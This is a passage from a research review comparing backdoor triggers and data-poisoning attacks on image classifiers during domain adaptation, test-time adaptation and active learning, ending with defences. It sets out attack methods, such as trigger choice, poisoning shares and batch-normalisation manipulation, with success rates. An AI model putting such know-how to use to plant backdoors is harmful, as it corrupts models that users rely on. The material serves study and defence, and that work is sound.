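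The paper attributes the perturbation trigger's lower success on the source model to data augmentation, even though the perturbation covers the whole image. This complicates the claim that triggers covering the whole image survive augmentation. Both can be true, since an augmented perturbation might be too weak to fool a clean network and still regular enough for a network to learn. But the explanation implies that covering the whole image does not preserve everything a trigger does.

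Results from other kinds of unlabelled training are mixed. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Li, Pang and colleagues, a pattern repeated over the whole image did far better than a patch fixed in one corner. In 2023, Shejwalkar and colleagues designed a trigger for semi-supervised learning that Sheng and colleagues describe as a repeated matrix of dots. But *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* had already shown that a small patch can work.

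*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* provides the most direct evidence against the general claim. Contrastive clustering trains a network to sort unlabelled pictures into groups, partly by teaching it to treat altered copies of the same picture alike. The attack pastes a patch of random colours at a random position in 10% of the pictures, with a different patch for each class. At test time, it adds a patch from another class. The researchers also tried four triggers that are not confined to a patch, again poisoning 10% of the pictures. The table shows clustering accuracy, the percentage of pictures in the correct group, so a larger drop means a stronger attack.

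| Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 patch | 88.4 | 73.3 | 15.1 |
| Blended picture | 88.3 | 85.6 | 2.7 |
| Sine wave, as in SIG | 86.9 | 81.7 | 5.2 |
| Slight warping of the image | 89.5 | 84.0 | 5.5 |
| Change to selected frequencies | 88.9 | 85.8 | 3.1 |

The patch did nearly three times as much damage as the best alternative. Patches lowered a clean model's accuracy by only 0.5 points, so they did not simply hide the objects. However, the triggers were not matched for strength, and a patch can change the pixels beneath it much more than a faint wave does. The attack also succeeds if it scatters pictures into any wrong group, while an attack on adaptation has to move them into one particular class.

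Patch size mattered, but the largest patch was not the most effective. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points with a 40-pixel patch, 15.1 with a 50-pixel patch and 12.1 with a 60-pixel patch. The paper suggests that random crops and colour changes weaken the smallest patch and that the largest interferes with the picture's content. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not measure either effect. The pattern also mattered. In a separate test, three patches of the same general kind left accuracies of 77.9%, 73.2% and 83.1%, compared with 89.3% for a clean model.

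The same paper cites newer attacks that treat augmentation as a known part of training and are designed for it. Some use barely visible triggers made to suit the augmentations in self-supervised learning, and one, called Noisy Alignment, uses the random crops themselves. An attacker who picks a cartoon as the trigger has to hope that enough of it survives augmentation.

Sheng and colleagues may themselves have moved away from the full-image requirement, if their 2025 perturbation is indeed a patch. A crop is much less likely to remove most of a trigger of that size. A patch 100 pixels wide, even in a corner, would keep at least 46% of its area in every 224-pixel crop of a 256-pixel image.

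## Which trigger works better against adaptation?

In April 2025, Sheng and colleagues published what seems to be the only direct comparison of the two triggers on model adaptation. The blended picture and the universal perturbation did almost equally well on average across all the main results, but which one did better in a given experiment depended on the benchmark and the adaptation algorithm. The two triggers also differed in strength, so the results can't show which kind of pattern is better in itself.

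### Three benchmarks, two algorithms

Sheng and colleagues used three benchmarks: Office, OfficeHome and miniDomainNet, the 40-class version of DomainNet. Each task adapts a model from one domain to another, for example from paintings to sketches. OfficeHome and miniDomainNet have four domains each, which gives 12 tasks per benchmark. Office has three domains, and they dropped the two tasks that adapt to DSLR photographs because that domain is too small to poison. *SSDA* (2023), which tests a defence on the same benchmark, reports 498 DSLR images in 31 classes, or about 13 training images per class after a fifth are set aside for testing.

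Every task used 80% of the target-domain images as the unlabelled training set and the other 20% as the test set. The target class was always the first in alphabetical order. For the main results, the attacker knew the true labels and put the trigger on the target-class images in the training set. The victim model was a ResNet-50, tuned with the official code and settings for SHOT or NRC.

The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy in per cent.

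| Benchmark | Algorithm | ASR, blended | ASR, perturbation | Accuracy, no poisoning | Accuracy, blended | Accuracy, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | SHOT | 47.8 | 81.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| Office | NRC | 77.7 | 57.6 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| OfficeHome | SHOT | 80.8 | 75.8 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| OfficeHome | NRC | 86.9 | 48.6 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| miniDomainNet | SHOT | 45.2 | 77.5 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 78.5 |
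| miniDomainNet | NRC | 50.3 | 51.4 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 80.2 |

Each trigger has the higher ASR in three of the six rows. The averages over all six are 64.8% for the blended picture and 65.4% for the perturbation.

The adaptation algorithm affected the two triggers in opposite ways on every benchmark. The perturbation did 24 to 27 points better with SHOT than with NRC, while the blended picture did 5 to 30 points better with NRC. The perturbation led by more than 30 points on Office and miniDomainNet with SHOT, and the blended picture led by 20 points on Office and 38 on OfficeHome with NRC.

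Sheng and colleagues do not explain this pattern. Perhaps NRC learns a trigger only if triggered images become each other's neighbours. A cartoon laid over the whole photograph may shift the features of all the poisoned images in a similar way. If the perturbation covers only part of the photograph, as the 2025 settings suggest, the rest may still determine which images are neighbours. Counting how many neighbours of each poisoned image also carry the trigger would test this.

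The two triggers have nearly the same effect on clean accuracy, never differing by more than half a point. The largest average loss was 1.3 points, for the perturbation with SHOT on miniDomainNet. A user who checked only overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect either trigger.

### How firm are the differences?

On Office, the trigger with the higher average also did better on all four tasks, the perturbation with SHOT and the blended picture with NRC. On miniDomainNet with NRC, the perturbation's average lead of 1.1 points means little because large differences between tasks cancel out. When the source model had learned from real photographs, the perturbation reached 62.0% and the blended picture 20.9%. When it had learned from sketches, the blended picture reached 78.1% and the perturbation 44.4%.

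Some of the test sets are also small. According to *SSDA*, Office's webcam domain has 795 images, so a test set of one fifth would have 159. The clean accuracies reported for this domain match whole numbers of images out of 159, but the ASRs match whole numbers out of 155. For example, 41.9% is 65 images and 64.5% is 100. Sheng and colleagues probably left out four test images already in the target class, as the stricter definition of Turner and colleagues requires. If so, correct answers on the target class do not inflate these rates.

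With 155 test images, chance in which images are included can shift a rate near 50% by about 8 points either way. This is unlikely to explain the gap between 41.9% for the blended picture and 64.5% for the perturbation with SHOT on the Amazon-to-Webcam task. The effect of chance in training is harder to judge, because the tables give one figure per result and don't show how much it varies over repeated runs.

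The choice of target class adds another uncertainty. The alphabetical rule picks a different object in each benchmark, so the choice of object may partly explain a difference in results between Office and OfficeHome. The target class could also affect the two triggers unequally, because the attacker computes the perturbation for that class but uses the same cartoon for every class.

How the attacker selects images to poison can matter as much as the trigger. With SHOT on OfficeHome, the blended picture beat the perturbation by 5 points, but the perturbation gained 15 points when the attacker used CLIP's pseudo-labels and poisoned more images.

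### The triggers were not equally strong

In the 2024 experiments, blending in the cartoon could change a pixel by up to 51 levels out of 255, while the universal perturbation could change it by at most 10, so the comparison favours the cartoon.

The 2025 version raised the bound on the perturbation to 0.5 and, according to the implementation details, confined the perturbation to a patch. The patch is 120 pixels wide for Office and 100 for the other benchmarks, or about 29% and 20% of the area of a 224 × 224 image. The main text does not give the patch's position, the cartoon's blend weight in this version, or the scale of the 0.5 bound.

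How much a bound of 0.5 lets the attacker change a pixel depends heavily on the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the bound allows a change of about 128 levels, enough to turn mid-grey black or white. But networks such as ResNet-50 usually receive normalised images, where the pipeline has subtracted an average colour and divided the result by a standard deviation of roughly 0.225. On that scale, 0.5 corresponds to 0.5 × 0.225 × 255, or about 29 levels. A scale of 0 to 255 is implausible, since a change of half a level would vanish when the attacker saved the image.

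One way to compare a strong patch with a weak full-image pattern is the root-mean-square change: square the change at each pixel, average over the whole image and take the square root. For a pattern with bound $b$ that covers a share $a$ of the image, this cannot exceed

$$b\sqrt{a}$$

| Perturbation | Largest change to a pixel (levels) | Share of image | Largest root-mean-square change (levels) |
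|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 2025, if the bound applies to normalised images | 29 | 20–29% | 13–15 |
| 2025, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 | 128 | 20–29% | 57–68 |

If the cartoon and the photograph differ by 80 levels at every pixel, a blend at 0.2 changes the image by 16 levels. The 2025 perturbation would then be either about as strong as the blended cartoon or roughly four times as strong, depending on the scale.

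Even if two triggers changed images by the same root-mean-square amount, a model might learn one more easily than the other, as the tests with checkerboards, stripes and noise showed. A person might also spot one more easily. A patch with sharp edges looks very different from a faint cartoon, and the main text reports no test with human viewers. The data supplier has to get the images past the user, so a trigger's success rate is hard to interpret without some measure of how visible it is.

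### Why the 2024 and 2025 results cannot be pooled

The 2024 version of the paper lists individual results for several source domains. The table shows their averages over the three target domains beside the 2025 averages for the same source domains. All figures are ASRs in per cent with true-label selection.

| Source domain | Algorithm | Blended, 2024 | Blended, 2025 | Perturbation, 2024 | Perturbation, 2025 |
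|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art (OfficeHome) | SHOT | 22.2 | 89.2 | 9.4 | 70.7 |
| Clip art (OfficeHome) | NRC | 23.9 | 87.9 | 6.8 | 36.0 |
| Product photographs (OfficeHome) | SHOT | 24.2 | 62.5 | 25.1 | 78.2 |
| Product photographs (OfficeHome) | NRC | 30.3 | 89.3 | 29.8 | 51.8 |
| Paintings (miniDomainNet) | SHOT | 13.7 | 44.5 | 23.1 | 73.0 |
| Paintings (miniDomainNet) | NRC | 10.4 | 43.1 | 19.6 | 44.1 |
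| Real photographs (miniDomainNet) | SHOT | 9.4 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 87.8 |
| Real photographs (miniDomainNet) | NRC | 14.9 | 20.9 | 28.7 | 62.0 |

Every rate is higher in 2025, by 6 to 67 points. A stronger perturbation and a different surrogate could explain the increase in the last column, but not the increase in the blended trigger's success, because the attacker uses the same cartoon in both versions and, with true labels, selects images in the same way.

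A heavier blend might explain the jump on OfficeHome, but it would probably also have raised the blended trigger's average with SHOT on Office, which hardly moved, from 49.3% to 47.8%. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the jump either. With SHOT and the blended trigger, models from the clip-art domain averaged 74.4% in 2024 and 73.6% in 2025, so adaptation worked about equally well. Something else in the attack or its measurement probably changed, and the 2025 paper doesn't discuss the increase.

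The ranking also followed a different pattern in 2024, when the algorithm hardly mattered and the benchmark mattered more. The perturbation's ASR with SHOT was within 5 points of its ASR with NRC in each of these rows. The perturbation led in all four miniDomainNet rows. On OfficeHome, the blended picture led clearly when the model was adapted from clip art, and the triggers tied when it was adapted from product photographs.

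So the perturbation's large advantage with SHOT appeared only after Sheng and colleagues changed how they made the perturbation. The advantage may come from that particular patch, or from the surrogate used to make it, rather than from universal perturbations in general. The 2024 results would fit the idea that a partial patch is harder for NRC to learn, since the 2024 perturbation covered the whole image. But too much changed between the versions to single out one cause.

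Pooling the two sets of results would wrongly treat all these changes as evidence about the triggers. It would also hide how much the outcome depends on the target domain. In 2024, the perturbation reached 52.1% with SHOT when a model trained on real photographs adapted to sketches, but 14.2% when the same source model adapted to paintings. The 2025 tables average over target domains for both of the larger benchmarks, so they don't show whether such gaps remain.

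### Other networks and smaller shares of the data

Sheng and colleagues repeated the attack on five other networks, using only the blended trigger with SHOT on OfficeHome. The table shows the average ASR in per cent over all 12 tasks, and the lowest and highest averages for a single source domain. The ResNet-50 row comes from the main results.

| Network | Average ASR | Lowest source domain | Highest source domain | Clean accuracy after poisoning |
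|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.8 | 62.5 | 89.2 | 70.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 72.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 72.5 | 65.7 | 78.5 | 79.3 |
| MobileNet | 60.2 | 26.8 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| VGG-16 | 56.2 | 26.1 | 76.8 | 62.5 |
| ViT-Base | 48.4 | 32.5 | 65.5 | 70.7 |

The blended trigger thus also works on networks other than ResNet-50. It worked best on the two ResNets, but these results don't reveal a simple rule for which networks are most vulnerable. Higher clean accuracy didn't reliably make a network safer or more vulnerable. ConvNeXt, for example, had the highest clean accuracy and a middling ASR. With VGG-16 and MobileNet, the attack did badly when the source domain was product photographs and much better otherwise.

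The average ASR of 48.4% for ViT-Base may be too low. After poisoning, its models from the clip-art domain classified only 56.1% of clean images correctly, compared with at least 73% for the other source domains. With the paper's defence they reached 81.0%, so at least one of the undefended runs may have gone wrong. Clip art also gave ViT-Base its lowest ASR, and without that domain the average rises to 53.6%.

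There are no matching results for the perturbation. This is a serious gap because a perturbation may work well on one network and poorly on another, whereas anyone can blend the cartoon without knowing the victim's network. Sheng and colleagues state that the surrogate and the source model always have different architectures, but the main text does not name the surrogate. The perturbation's success on ResNet-50 may therefore be partly due to a favourable pairing with the surrogate.

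The poisoning-rate experiment also covers only the blended trigger on OfficeHome. The target class makes up about 2.5% of the images, so the attacker reaches a 2.5% poisoning rate by poisoning the whole class. OfficeHome has 15,500 images in four domains, so the average training set has about 3,100 images, of which about 78 are poisoned at that rate. A higher poisoning rate raised the ASR, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

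It is unknown how the two triggers compare when the attacker controls only part of the class, and their ranking could change. With few poisoned images, a perturbation that already resembles the target class might depend less on training, or a large cartoon might be easier to learn.

### What the trigger does to a clean model

The three main tables give no attack success rate (ASR) for the source model or for the model adapted without poisoning. They therefore do not show whether a trigger works because the model learned a backdoor or because the trigger would also fool an unpoisoned model.

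The gap is more serious for the 2025 perturbation than for the 2024 one. The 2024 perturbation had an ASR below 2% on some OfficeHome tasks even after poisoning, so it could hardly have been fooling those models. We can't assume the same of the 2025 perturbation, because its bound is about 3 to 13 times as large and it was probably made with a different surrogate.

As in 2024, the results with defences give a rough check on how much of the trigger's success came from poisoning. Sheng and colleagues' own defence reduced the perturbation's average ASR on OfficeHome to 2.6% with SHOT and 1.7% with NRC. Nearly all of its success there probably came from poisoning, unless the defence also made the models less sensitive to perturbations.

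The results on the other benchmarks are less clear. With the defence, the perturbation's success rates were 15.4% on Office and 20.2% on miniDomainNet for SHOT, and 6.0% and 14.5% for NRC. These successes could come from what is left of the backdoor, or from the perturbation fooling the model without it. The worst case for the perturbation is that they were all fooling and would have occurred at the same rate without the defence. Subtracting them would still leave the perturbation ahead of the blended picture's full rate with SHOT, at 66.2% against 47.8% on Office and 57.3% against 45.2% on miniDomainNet. With NRC on miniDomainNet, the perturbation would drop from 51.4% to 36.9% and lose its lead.

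The blended Hello Kitty picture needs the same control. It is mostly white, so mixing it into a photograph might by itself make the model more likely to classify some images as pale objects. This effect is probably small, but it must be measured before it can be subtracted.

### What would settle the ranking

No independent replication of this comparison appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest recent papers give the attacker or the victim different resources. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, a pretrained model also adapts to new data, but it selects the images it is least sure about and trains on them after people label them. The attacker can alter some of the new images and has access to the current model before it selects any. A trigger in this setting benefits from correct human labels, which SHOT and NRC don't have.

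*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) considers a data supplier much like the one in adaptation. This attacker knows the classification task and can poison the unlabelled images, but cannot touch the model. But the victim also has a labelled dataset that the attacker cannot reach, so the class information used in training comes from a trustworthy source. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* uses no labels, but its attacker knows the victim's architecture and training objective. None of these settings can replace a test on SHOT or NRC.

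Such a test would have to vary the trigger's content while keeping its size and strength the same. Researchers could compare the cartoon, the perturbation and a meaningless random pattern, using each once across the full image and once as a patch in the same place. They could match the triggers on root-mean-square change in one run and on how often people notice them in another. Testing several strengths would show whether one trigger works best at every strength or only at some.

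Each trigger would also need a control test on a model adapted to the same images without the trigger. Testing the poisoned model with a different cartoon, or with a perturbation computed for another class, would show whether it had learned the trigger itself or reacted to any disturbance.

Testing several target classes and repeating the runs would show how much the results vary. Testing several surrogate architectures would show how much the perturbation depends on the surrogate happening to match the attacked model. Office's webcam domain is too small to measure modest differences reliably. An average OfficeHome domain would supply about 775 test images, which would reduce the uncertainty from the choice of images to about 3.5 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%.

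If the random pattern worked as well as the other two triggers at equal strength, the content of the trigger would matter little and the 2025 ranking would mostly reflect size and amplitude. If the perturbation kept its lead with SHOT after its effect on the clean model was subtracted, that would be good evidence that class features help a model learn a trigger. If the cartoon beat both the perturbation and the random pattern, that would support the original argument for recognisable pictures, which so far rests mainly on experiments with labelled faces.

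## Do these triggers work through the source model or during online adaptation?

The attacks compared so far hide the trigger in the unlabelled images that a user adapts to. A malicious model supplier can instead plant it earlier, by training the source model on labelled, poisoned images. The model then responds to the trigger before adaptation begins, and the backdoor only has to survive the user's tuning on clean images, which hand-made triggers often do. Universal perturbations can also mislead an adapted model that nobody has poisoned. Attackers can also target models that adapt while in use, or adaptation where people label some of the new data, but not all of these attacks leave a trigger that works again later.

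### What remains after the user's tuning

Sheng and colleagues were among the first to test the model supplier's attack, in *AdaptGuard*. They poisoned 10% of the source images with a blended picture or the SIG wave, trained a ResNet-50 on the poisoned dataset, and adapted it to clean target images with SHOT or NRC.

For comparison, they computed two universal perturbations on source models trained without poisoning, one with Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' image-by-image method and the other with GAP. Each perturbation could change a pixel by at most 10 levels. They added these perturbations only to test images.

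The table gives percentage accuracy on test images with the trigger or perturbation, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Without either, the adapted models scored about 88% on Office and 71% on OfficeHome.

| Attack | Office, before adaptation | Office, SHOT | Office, NRC | OfficeHome, before adaptation | OfficeHome, SHOT | OfficeHome, NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 0.7 | 16.8 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 30.6 | 25.0 |
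| SIG wave | 6.2 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 3.1 | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Image-by-image perturbation | 42.4 | 69.2 | 61.9 | 17.9 | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| GAP perturbation | 34.2 | 57.6 | 53.2 | 22.8 | 40.5 | 37.6 |

Adaptation weakened every attack but stopped none of them. With SHOT on Office, the blended picture still lowered the model's accuracy by about 72 points and the wave by about 52. The losses were smaller on DomainNet126, a version of DomainNet with 126 classes, where the blended picture lowered accuracy by 28 points with SHOT and the wave by 11.

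### Lost accuracy is not attack success

These figures measure how often the model misclassified triggered images from non-target classes, whether it chose the attacker's class or another wrong one. The ASR for the blended picture with SHOT on Office is therefore at most about 83%, the model's error rate on these images. If the model chose other wrong classes as often as it does without a trigger, about 12% of the time, the ASR would be about 72%.

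The true figure may be even lower. Sheng and colleagues tracked both measures on one OfficeHome task, from artistic images to product photographs, and found that the ASR dropped quickly at the start of adaptation. The model stopped assigning many triggered images to the target class but still misclassified them. This is hardly an improvement for someone who needs correct predictions, but the attacker no longer controls which class the model predicts for those images.

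The perturbations in this experiment are meant to change predictions in any direction, so they have no target class. They are still relevant to the control that was missing from the comparison of triggers. When a clean source model was adapted with SHOT on clean images, the adapted model lost 27 points on OfficeHome to one perturbation and 31 to the other. So at least some of the errors that a perturbation trigger causes after poisoning could also occur without poisoning.

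We can't tell from this how much of the ASR in the data supplier's attack came from such errors. The model supplier computes the perturbation on the same model that the user later tunes, whereas the data supplier has only a surrogate. The "sea lion" experiments also showed that a perturbation can cause many errors without making the network predict the class the attacker wants.

The supplier can do more damage by computing a separate perturbation for each test image. With changes of at most 4 levels per pixel, this reduced the accuracy of SHOT-adapted models to 11.1% on Office and 13.7% on OfficeHome. But it changes the predictions only for those images, and the supplier has to obtain each one and compute a new perturbation for it, so there is no reusable trigger.

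### Attack success with three hand-made triggers

*SSDA* does report the ASR for three triggers used by its model supplier: a BadNets patch, a blended picture and WaNet, which slightly warps the image instead of adding anything to it. In one test, all three had an ASR of 100% on a model trained on real-world photographs. After SHOT adapted the model to clean artistic images, the ASR was still 99.6% for the patch, 98.1% for the blended picture and 99.9% for WaNet.

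Other tasks gave lower rates. The table shows the lowest, highest and average ASR (%) after SHOT across six tasks on each benchmark, with averages calculated from the individual figures.

| Trigger | OfficeHome, average | OfficeHome, range | Office, average | Office, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 86.7 | 74.2–96.3 | 83.7 | 38.6–100 |
| Blended picture | 70.8 | 27.0–95.0 | 81.9 | 38.1–100 |
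| WaNet | 92.1 | 82.9–98.9 | 86.7 | 42.6–100 |

The triggers rank very differently here than in the data supplier's attack, where the BadNets patch did much worse than the blended picture on the one task reported. In this attack, the patch and WaNet, which contains no picture, both did better on average than the blended picture. When the attacker can teach a trigger with false labels, the trigger apparently doesn't need recognisable content, and a small patch can work as well as a pattern that covers the whole image.

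Neither paper poisons the source data with a universal perturbation, so it is unknown whether one would survive adaptation better than a hand-made trigger if the source model had learned both.

### Why clean tuning removes so little

The earlier toy example suggests an explanation. The supplier delivers a model in which $b$, the learned link from the trigger to the target class, is already large. Training changes $b$ in proportion to $s$, the strength of the trigger feature. The user's images don't contain the trigger, so $s$ is zero and tuning doesn't change $b$.

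In a real network, the filters that detect the trigger also respond somewhat to ordinary images, so tuning on those images can change the filters as a side effect. If it does, more tuning should damage the backdoor more.

The Office results fit this. When the target domain was DSLR or webcam photographs, the average ASR was 99% for the patch, 93% for the blended picture and nearly 100% for WaNet. When the target domain was Amazon, which has several times as many images, the averages were 54%, 59% and 60%. SHOT makes a fixed number of passes through the data, so it makes more updates when the target domain is larger.

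The model trained on DSLR images with the patch kept an ASR of 100% on webcam images but only 68.5% on Amazon images, so a weak source model can't explain the difference. However, DSLR and webcam photographs also look much alike, so adapting from one to the other changes the model less. The size of the target domain doesn't explain everything either, because *SSDA*'s OfficeHome results vary widely by trigger. When the model was adapted from clip art to real-world photographs, the blended picture's ASR fell to 27.0% while the patch's stayed at 92.7%.

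The choice of adaptation algorithm matters too, but the two papers disagree about how. Sheng and colleagues conclude that SHOT weakens backdoors more than NRC does, because tuning on pseudo-labels resembles the fine-tuning used to remove backdoors. *SSDA* compares four algorithms on the patch, including G-SFDA and AaD, which this report hasn't discussed. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Algorithm | Art → clip art | Clip art → art |
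|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 74.2 | 96.3 |
| NRC | 60.7 | 83.9 |
| G-SFDA | 97.2 | 99.6 |
| AaD | 79.0 | 67.7 |

NRC had a lower ASR than SHOT on both tasks. The papers used different triggers and measures, and NRC may also classify more triggered images into wrong classes other than the target, which would lower both the ASR and the accuracy. None of the four algorithms reliably removed the backdoor.

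### When a model adapts while in use

SHOT and NRC adapt a model once, before deployment. In online test-time adaptation, the model keeps adapting to the images that users submit, making a small update on each batch before returning its predictions. Sheng and colleagues, who studied malicious data suppliers, expect a backdoor to be harder to plant this way because each batch changes the model so little. Many online methods also update only a scale and an offset for each of the network's channels, which leaves little room to store a new association.

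An attacker can nevertheless influence other people's predictions by sending images to the same service. Many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's average from each internal value and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the value for image $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a victim's image has the value 4 and the other three images in the batch have 2, 1 and 1. The mean is 2, and the victim's normalised value is about 1.6. If an attacker controls the last two images and alters them so that both have the value 5, the mean rises to 4 and the victim's normalised value drops to 0. The rest of the network then receives a different value for the victim's image, even though the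 image itself hasn't changed.

Most attacks of this kind don't use a trigger. Su and colleagues' RTTDP (2024) and Rifat and colleagues' FCA (2025) can aim for a chosen class, but they affect every image of a victim class, such as all stop signs. In *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), Nguyen and Nguyen instead try to change only the predictions for images with a trigger. They use two hand-made triggers, a patch in all four corners and the SIG wave. The attacker has a copy of the original model but can't see other users' images and doesn't know which adaptation algorithm the service runs.

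The attacker uses the copy to simulate mixed batches of the attacker's own images. Some of these images carry the trigger and stand in for victims' images, while others carry small perturbations. The attacker adjusts the perturbations until the copy assigns the stand-ins to the target class, then submits the perturbed images to the real service. The trigger is separate from these perturbations and appears on the victim's image, for instance as a sticker on an object that the victim photographs.

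Nguyen and Nguyen tested the attack on standard image datasets artificially corrupted with effects such as noise, blur and fog. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the five adaptation algorithms they tested.

| Collection | Wave, no attack | Wave, attack | Patch, no attack | Patch, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 3.0 | 92.0 | 3.1 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.1 | 74.3 | 0.9 | 90.8 |
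| ImageNet-C | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.1 | 91.0 |

In the columns without an attack, neither trigger did much on its own, so nearly all of the effect came from the attacker's images. RTTDP and FCA in their original form had an ASR below 9% on CIFAR-10-C, as expected of attacks that weren't designed around a trigger.

The attacker also wants the service's other predictions to look normal, which conflicts with the main aim. When Nguyen and Nguyen added the two objectives, the wave trigger's attack success rate on CIFAR-10-C fell from 87.4% to 37.7%. They raised it to 91.0% by giving the attack priority whenever the objectives conflicted.

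The high success rates depend on the attacker supplying half of every batch, which is a generous assumption. The ASR averaged about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and was about 38% when the share was mostly near 10%. Even a tenth of every batch could be a lot to supply on a busy public service.

The attacker can reuse this trigger in that the same patch works on many victims' images, but only when the attacker's images are in the same batch. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test whether the trigger still works in later batches after the attacker stops. If the effect comes mainly from the shared mean and variance, it should disappear at once, because the next batch has its own mean and variance. If the small updates also store part of the effect, some of it could last. Without that test, these results don't contradict the expectation that a lasting backdoor is hard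 to plant online.

### When people label the new images

A model can also adapt through active learning, in which people label the new images for which its predictions are least certain. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* shows that an attacker can plant a lasting, reusable trigger in this setting without changing any labels.

The attack, called ALA, starts with target-class images for which the current model's predictions are uncertain. It adds a trigger to them and searches for small changes, such as noise or blur, that make the predictions more uncertain. The model is then more likely to select the images for labeling, and a person labels them correctly.

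The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding the SIG wave to 0.5% of the new images. The model could select 10% of the pool for labelling over ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of the poisoned images selected under each of four selection rules, and the final ASR in per cent.

| Selection rule | Poisoned images selected | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 16.4 |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 35.5 | 30.0 |
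| Highest entropy | 89.4 | 43.7 |
| Lowest top probability | 95.8 | 48.2 |

Selection raises the proportion of poisoned images in the labelled set. In a pool of 10,000 images, the attacker would alter 50, and the model would select 1,000 for labelling. Under the last rule, about 48 of those 1,000 would carry the trigger, compared with about 4 under random selection. If the ten classes were equally common among the labelled images, those 48 would make up nearly half of the labelled images in the target class.

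The images are also unusually good for teaching a trigger. The researchers built the pool from images the model misclassified, so the model initially gives the correct class a low probability. Training with a correct human label then pushes the model strongly towards the trigger, much as a false label does in dirty-label poisoning. SHOT or NRC would probably give the same image the wrong pseudo-label.

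The kind of trigger mattered a good deal. In one comparison with 1% of the images poisoned, the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues stayed at an ASR of about 10%, no better than without a backdoor, even when the researchers forced the model to select every poisoned image. SIG approached 100% when selection was forced. However, its wave had a strength of 50, presumably out of 255, which is two and a half times what Barni and colleagues used in training. The paper calls the wave imperceptible, but a person labeling the images might well notice bands that strong.

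The attacker also needs access to the current model. When the researchers prepared the images on a different model, both the selection rate and the ASR fell to about the level of random selection. Networks of similar accuracy can make uncertain predictions on different images, so a surrogate helps little in getting images selected.

### When adaptation keeps its source data

Many older adaptation methods, which still use the labelled source data, try to make the two domains' features similar so that a classifier trained on one also works on the other. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can exploit this by adding images to the labelled source data. These attacks cause errors but don't plant a trigger.

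They first prove a limit on how well such methods can work:

$$e_T \ge d - e_S - D$$

Here $e_T$ and $e_S$ are the error rates on the target and source domains, $D$ is the distance between the two domains' feature distributions, and $d$ is how much the correct labels differ between source and target images with the same features. Training makes $e_S$ and $D$ small, but the user can't measure $d$ without target labels. If $d$ is 0.9, $e_S$ is 0.02 and $D$ is 0.05, the model gets at least 83% of the target images wrong, even though both terms the user can measure are small.

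The attacker aims to increase $d$. Mehra and colleagues added mislabelled target-domain images, equal to 10% of the target data, to the source data. For digits, they labelled each 1 as a 2, each 2 as a 3 and so on. DANN, a widely used algorithm, then matched the wrong classes to each other. Its accuracy in adapting from MNIST to another set of handwritten digits fell from 92.2% to 1.0%. Mislabelled images from the source domain did no harm on the same task, because the many correctly labelled ones outweighed them.

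The effect was smaller on Office, where the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. DANN's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 59.8% when it adapted from Amazon to DSLR, and from 64.7% to 17.6% when it adapted from DSLR to Amazon.

A variant of this attack uses the blended-trigger formula to mix a faint target-domain image into a source-domain image, then gives the result a false label. A mixing weight of only 0.05 reduced DANN's accuracy from 76.2% to 27.4% when it adapted from plain digits to digits with coloured backgrounds. The mixed-in image varies, so the model has no fixed trigger pattern to learn, and the attacker adds nothing to the test images.

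Mehra and colleagues also tried poisoning with correctly labeled images, this time to change the prediction for a single test image. They slightly altered source or target images to bring their features close to that image's, then added them to the source data. This worked on a simple task with only 3s and 8s, and needed smaller changes when the altered images came from the target domain. The attacker has to choose the test image before training, and another test image would need a new set of poisoned images.

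## How well do defences stop each kind of trigger?

Most backdoor defences need data or labels that a user of model adaptation doesn't have. *SSDA* groups several well-known defences by what they require. SPECTRE, which looks for statistical outliers among the training images, needs the source data. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, and NAD retrains the suspect model under the guidance of a cleaner copy. Both need labels for the target images. Labelled photographs from elsewhere are a poor substitute, because these methods are designed for clean images from the domain in which the model works.

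Having the missing data may not be enough either. In the AdaptGuard experiments, Sheng and colleagues gave half of the clean source images to ANP, a method that removes neurons whose behaviour is unusually easy to disturb. On Office with SHOT, accuracy on images with the blended picture rose only from 16.8% to 18.1%. On OfficeHome, ANP damaged the source models trained on real-world photographs with the SIG wave so badly that, after adaptation, they classified only 2.4% of clean images correctly.

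The defences DiffAdapt and MixAdapt protect against a malicious data supplier by relying on the source model, which is still clean. AdaptGuard and SSDA protect against a malicious model supplier by relying on the target images, which are clean in that case. An attacker who supplied both the model and the images would undermine all four defences.

### Giving a suspicious class less weight

DiffAdapt comes from the 2025 version of the data supplier study by Sheng and colleagues. It assumes that a little random noise will hardly change a model's prediction for an image if a trigger determines that prediction, but will change it more if the prediction is based on the object itself.

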